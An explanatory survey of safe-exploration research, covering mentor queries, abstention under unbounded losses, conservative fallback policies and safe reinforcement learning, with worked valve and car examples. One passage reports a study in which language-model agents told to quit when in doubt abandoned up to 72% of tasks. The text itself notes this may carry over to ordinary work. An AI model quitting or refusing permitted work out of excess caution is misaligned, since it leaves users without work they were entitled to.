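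On the graded valve with θ = 0.6 and 10,000 rounds, μ is about 6,000. With r = 0.01, no mistake the controller makes on its own can do more than about 100 units of damage. DAgger treats μ as a property of the task, while the familiarity test reduces the damage by handing control to the mentor wherever a mistake might be very harmful. EnsembleDAgger also calls the mentor in unfamiliar states, but it has no assumption like local generalization and no bound on the number of mistakes, so its limit on familiarity doesn't imply a limit on damage.

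### Distances, policies and dimensions

The familiarity test needs exact distances between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data, which they call a major open problem. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have studied such detection widely for tasks like image classification, but less for agents, which pose the greatest safety risks.

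A detector that misjudges every distance by a factor of two would only double the bound on damage. Treating an unfamiliar state as familiar is more serious, because nothing limits the harm a mistake there could do. The expected total number of such mistakes therefore has to tend to zero, as the regret does, so a detector that misses a fixed 1% of unfamiliar states would not be good enough.

The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. In the version for smooth inputs, it approximates this class with a finite list and keeps a weight for every policy on it. The proof allows for up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of rounds and d is the VC dimension. For 10,000 rounds, that is 410,000 policies if d is 1, but about 10^56 if d is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

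In this model, the mentor must also be unusually consistent, following a fixed policy that gives the same answer every time the same input comes up. If operators work in shifts and disagree about a pressure of 0.5, no single policy fits their answers, and a stored answer may not match what the current operator would do at a nearby pressure. An operator who occasionally makes a mistake causes the same problem.

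The mentor also needs to be safe, because the guarantee only compares the agent with the mentor. If the operator is bound to destroy the plant eventually, the controller's regret tends to zero no matter what the controller does. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the system at all if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

The number of dimensions is the most severe limit. With ten dimensions, the number of queries grows as T^(21/22), which is barely sublinear. That means querying in more than half of the rounds in a run of a million, and the rate falls to 10% only at 10^22 rounds. With the constants set to one as before, the bound on damage drops below 1 only after about 10^44 rounds. Most real inputs, such as camera images, have far more than ten dimensions, although a good representation might need fewer.

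This exponent is so poor because the agent has to cover the space with examples, not because errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for regret in 2012, for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable. The agent learns only from queries, so each example requires a query. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, as recordings of the mentor did for Li and Zhang's hybrid method.

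Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) avoid the problem of dimensions. Their exponent is close to 2/3, and their agent doesn't need to measure distances. But it has to weigh many models of the environment, the kind of calculation Plaut and colleagues set out to avoid. In another follow-up, *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that has no mentor and must decide when to abstain.

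## Abstaining when no mentor is available

A mentor may be too expensive to provide for every deployed system, or may not arrive in time. Liaw and Plaut's agent has no mentor. In each round it sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains, for a reward of exactly zero, or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 unit but can lose any amount.

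Liaw and Plaut make three main assumptions:

- the inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution;
- the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs;
- the agent knows one point where committing earns a positive reward.

An input's distance from this known point measures how unfamiliar it is. The agent observes the reward for committing, with random noise, only if it commits. Regret in each round is the shortfall against the better of committing and abstaining.

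Other work on abstention, such as *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang et al., 2026), assumes bounded rewards. With unbounded losses, the loss from a single trial can exceed the total reward possible in the rest of the run.

### Two impossibility results

Suppose committing earns 1 − L × distance, and the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution centred on the known point. This distribution produces extreme values so often that the average distance is infinite. Inputs between 100 and 200 units away add about 0.44 to the average, and each further doubling of the distance adds about 0.44 more.

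An agent that commits in the first round without looking at the input loses L times the distance, minus 1, so its expected regret is infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first doesn't help, because the first commitment is just as risky later, and neither does committing with a fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms have this flaw because they start by trying every action at least once.

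An agent that checks the distance first can avoid this loss, but may then have no safe way to learn. Suppose every input is at distance T from the known point, where T is again the number of rounds. In one possible world, committing always earns 1, and in the other, it earns 1 − LT at that distance. Both worlds satisfy the assumptions, and the agent can't tell them apart until it commits.

With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, an agent that ever commits loses 9,999 units on its first attempt in the bad world, while an agent that never commits forgoes 10,000 units in the good world. However an agent mixes these two strategies, its expected regret averaged over the two worlds is at least about 5,000. This amount grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

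In this second proof, the inputs move farther away as the run gets longer. If the input distribution stays fixed, a large enough region around the known point eventually contains almost all of the inputs.

### The trusted region

The algorithm uses this fact by expanding its region slowly with the planned length of the run:

1. It trusts all points within a distance of ln T of the known point, and divides this region into cubic cells with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
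2. If an input falls outside these cells, it abstains.
3. If an input falls inside a cell, it commits unless the evidence from that cell already shows harm. It calculates the average reward observed there, adds a margin for noise and another for variation within the cell, and stops committing in the cell for good if the total is below zero.

The algorithm is therefore pessimistic outside the region but optimistic inside it, where it commits in each cell until the results are bad enough for it to stop. In one dimension with L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the region extends 9.2 units in each direction and has about 400 cells. A commitment inside it can lose at most about 9.3 units, which rises to only about 14 units at a million rounds.

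When the harm is mild, the algorithm needs a lot of evidence before it stops. With a noise variance of 1, it typically commits about 83 times before giving up on a cell where the average reward is −1, but one or two commitments are enough when the average is −9.

The cell width w balances the loss from detecting harmful cells against the loss in cells the algorithm never gives up on. In a cell with an average loss of z per commitment, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/z² commitments to detect the harm, so it loses about 1/z in total. If the algorithm can't distinguish losses smaller than w from zero, it loses at most about 1/w in each harmful cell before detecting the harm, or about 1/w^(n+1) across the roughly 1/w^n cells. In the cells it never gives up on, it may lose about w per round, or wT over the run. The two totals are equal when w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

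The resulting bound on expected regret is of order

(L + noise variance) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T).

The second term counts the rounds in which the agent abstains because the input is too far away. It depends on how quickly distant inputs become rare.

| Chance of an input farther than r | Second term |
|---|---|
| e^(−cr²), as for a Gaussian | Tends to zero |
| e^(−cr) | T^(1−c) |
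| r^(−a), a power law | T/(ln T)^a |

Regret is sublinear in every case, but only barely when the inputs follow a power law. With Cauchy inputs, about 6.9% of inputs fall outside the region in a run of 10,000 rounds, and 2.3% still do in a run of a trillion. Liaw and Plaut note that an agent can do better if it knows about the power law and uses a region that grows as a small power of T.

The first term is also weak. With its constants set to one, it drops below T only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and about 10^390 rounds in ten. The algorithm also requires L and the noise variance as inputs, and it does not use some helpful evidence. For example, good results in a cell at the edge of the region could justify trusting the cells just beyond it, an improvement Liaw and Plaut suggest.

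### Simulations with rare and frequent extremes

Liaw and Plaut tested the algorithm on one-dimensional inputs in runs of up to 500,000 rounds, with ten random seeds. The inputs followed either a Gaussian distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution. Committing earned either 1 for every input or 1 minus the input's distance from the known point. In the second case, the agent should commit only within one unit of that point. They compared the algorithm with two fixed strategies and with Lipschitz UCB1, a standard algorithm that explores without regard to risk.

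The expected regret of the fixed strategies follows directly from the set-up. The table gives it for 500,000 rounds and describes how the two learning algorithms performed.

| Reward for committing | Inputs | Always commit | Always abstain | Lipschitz UCB1 | Trusted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| 1 | Cauchy | 0 | 500,000 | Good | Good |
| 1 − distance | Gaussian | 480,000 | 88,000 | Good | Good |
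| 1 − distance | Cauchy | Infinite | 140,000 | Very poor | Good |

Caution mattered only in the last row. In a run of 500,000 Cauchy inputs, the most distant one is typically about 460,000 units away, and committing on that input alone would lose almost as much as a perfect policy could earn by getting the maximum reward in all 500,000 rounds. The trusted-region algorithm abstained on such inputs. The number of cells it gave up on rose quickly at first, then levelled off.

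These simulations satisfy all the algorithm's assumptions, and Liaw and Plaut offer them only as an illustration. A harder test would use inputs with many dimensions, or a policy whose reward sometimes drops abruptly.

### What the mentor was supplying

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, describe abstaining as deferring "to a safe default or an expert". For an agent that is still learning, the difference matters. By querying an expert, the valve controller can learn what to do at a pressure of 0.5 without anyone trying the wrong setting. If it instead uses the safe default at 0.5 a thousand times, it stays safe but learns nothing. The trusted-region algorithm learns only when it commits to an action instead of abstaining, so it has to accept some losses, but it keeps each one small enough to matter little over a long run.

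An agent that won't accept such losses can fail to ever learn which actions are good. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes an example with a safe action that gives a fixed reward and an exploratory action that leads to either a good state or a bad one. The safe action has the same result in both cases, so taking it never changes the agent's beliefs. An agent that always judges actions by a pessimistic estimate may never explore, and its regret then grows linearly if the exploratory action leads to the good state.

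How much an agent loses by being cautious depends on how dangerous the world is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an experiment with two options, where the more rewarding one sometimes loses 1,000 units if the world is risky. Ordinary Bayesian agents that wrongly believed the world was mostly safe kept choosing that option and often suffered the loss. An agent that planned for the worst case avoided it, but had much higher regret than the others when the world was mostly safe.

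To apply the trusted-region algorithm to the valve, we must add a standby mode that is always safe and earns nothing. Suppose committing means opening the valve, which the controller knows is right at zero pressure. In the recoverable version, a wrong setting also earns nothing, so standing by has no advantage and the controller should always commit. The all-fatal variant violates the assumption about L, just as it violated local generalization.

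The graded variant satisfies that assumption if we count the plant's lost future income as a loss in the round in which it is destroyed. Over 10,000 rounds, opening the valve at a pressure d above θ then loses about 10,000d units on average, so L is about 10,000. The trusted region has a radius of 9.2, which covers every pressure from 0 to 1, so the controller would open the valve at least once in every cell. If θ is 0.3 and the pressures are uniformly random, the plant has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving.

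We can avoid this by measuring pressure in units 10,000 times smaller, which makes L equal to 1. The trusted region then ends at a pressure of about 0.0009. A single opening has at most about a 0.1% chance of destroying the plant, but the controller stands by in more than 99.9% of rounds because almost every input is too far from the known point, as in the second impossibility proof.

The regret bound treats L as fixed, but L grows with T because a longer run has more income to lose. Changing the units can't solve this problem. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a related limitation of their model, in which a long enough run can make up for any given loss. They suggest studying traps, where this is not true.

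The algorithm also needs moderately bad results to learn where to stop, but an error on the graded valve either destroys the plant or has no visible effect. The controller could learn from small errors if they caused leaks that a sensor could measure.

### When doing nothing is not safe

Abstaining is safe only if the situation doesn't become dangerous while the agent waits. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and may then be stationary in a lane of fast traffic. The reward for abstaining then depends on where the car is and what it did earlier, so it is no longer zero in every state.

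Some work on safe exploration avoids this problem by assumption. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give the agent an emergency stop that returns it to its starting state from anywhere. They add it because an agent can reach a state where every ordinary action is unsafe. They consider the stop natural for many safety-critical applications, since a person could intervene, but say that agents in hazardous environments should often avoid it because intervention is expensive. In the car example, someone would have to lift the car out of traffic.

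For software agents, stopping is often easier. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' instructions left out important details. In one task, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

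When agents were told they could quit, safety rose by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. When they were told to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Under these instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

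This was a favourable test for quitting, because the tasks were designed to be ambiguous and risky. It doesn't measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Quitting halfway through a task can also do harm. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that quit asked the user which address was right, which is a query. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping.

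### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent can switch to a policy that is known to be safe, such as pulling over, instead of doing nothing. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. In the version in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), the agent has a default action with a known reward, and its total reward must stay above a certain share of what the default would have earned.

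Suppose the default earns half a unit per round and the agent must earn at least 90% of what the default would have earned. After 1,000 rounds of the default, the agent has 500 units and can run 111 rounds of experiments that earn nothing. This works because each experiment can lose only a limited amount. The agent would have to wait much longer before risking an experiment that might lose 10,000 units. If the default earns nothing, as with abstention, the agent never builds up a reserve.

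*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to environments with states, where the agent must keep a separate safety cost below a limit. The agent starts by following a policy known to be safe and, unlike an abstaining agent, learns from the results. Once its estimates are precise enough, it tries other policies whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, it never chooses a policy that exceeds the limit, and its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

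The safe policy must stay below the limit by a known amount, because this gap lets the agent experiment. Halving the gap doubles the main term in the regret bound. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove that some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. They justify the assumption by saying that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint, though a car in traffic has no such policy.

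In these results, "zero violation" means that the expected cost of an episode stays within a limit, so accidents can still happen. The limit must be higher than the cost of the safe policy, so it can't be zero. If the cost is 1 when the plant is destroyed and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of destruction in every episode.

A fallback policy also has to start early enough. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later states, switching to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the agent's reserve. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the emergency stop of Wachi and colleagues because it can in effect "stop time" in any state. The paper's method, SOOPER, checks before each action whether the fallback would still be safe afterwards.

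SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the intended action and then following the fallback, and compares the total with the episode's budget. If the budget is 25 and the agent has used 10, it takes the action when the estimate is 12 and switches to the fallback when the estimate is 16. Between episodes, the agent practises in a learned model of the environment, where a run ends whenever it would have needed the fallback. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it gradually learns which other behaviour is safe.

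Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, using a fallback that came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the fallback and stayed within the safety limit throughout, in all five repetitions. But the car was reset after every episode, and they leave learning in a single run without resets as an open problem.
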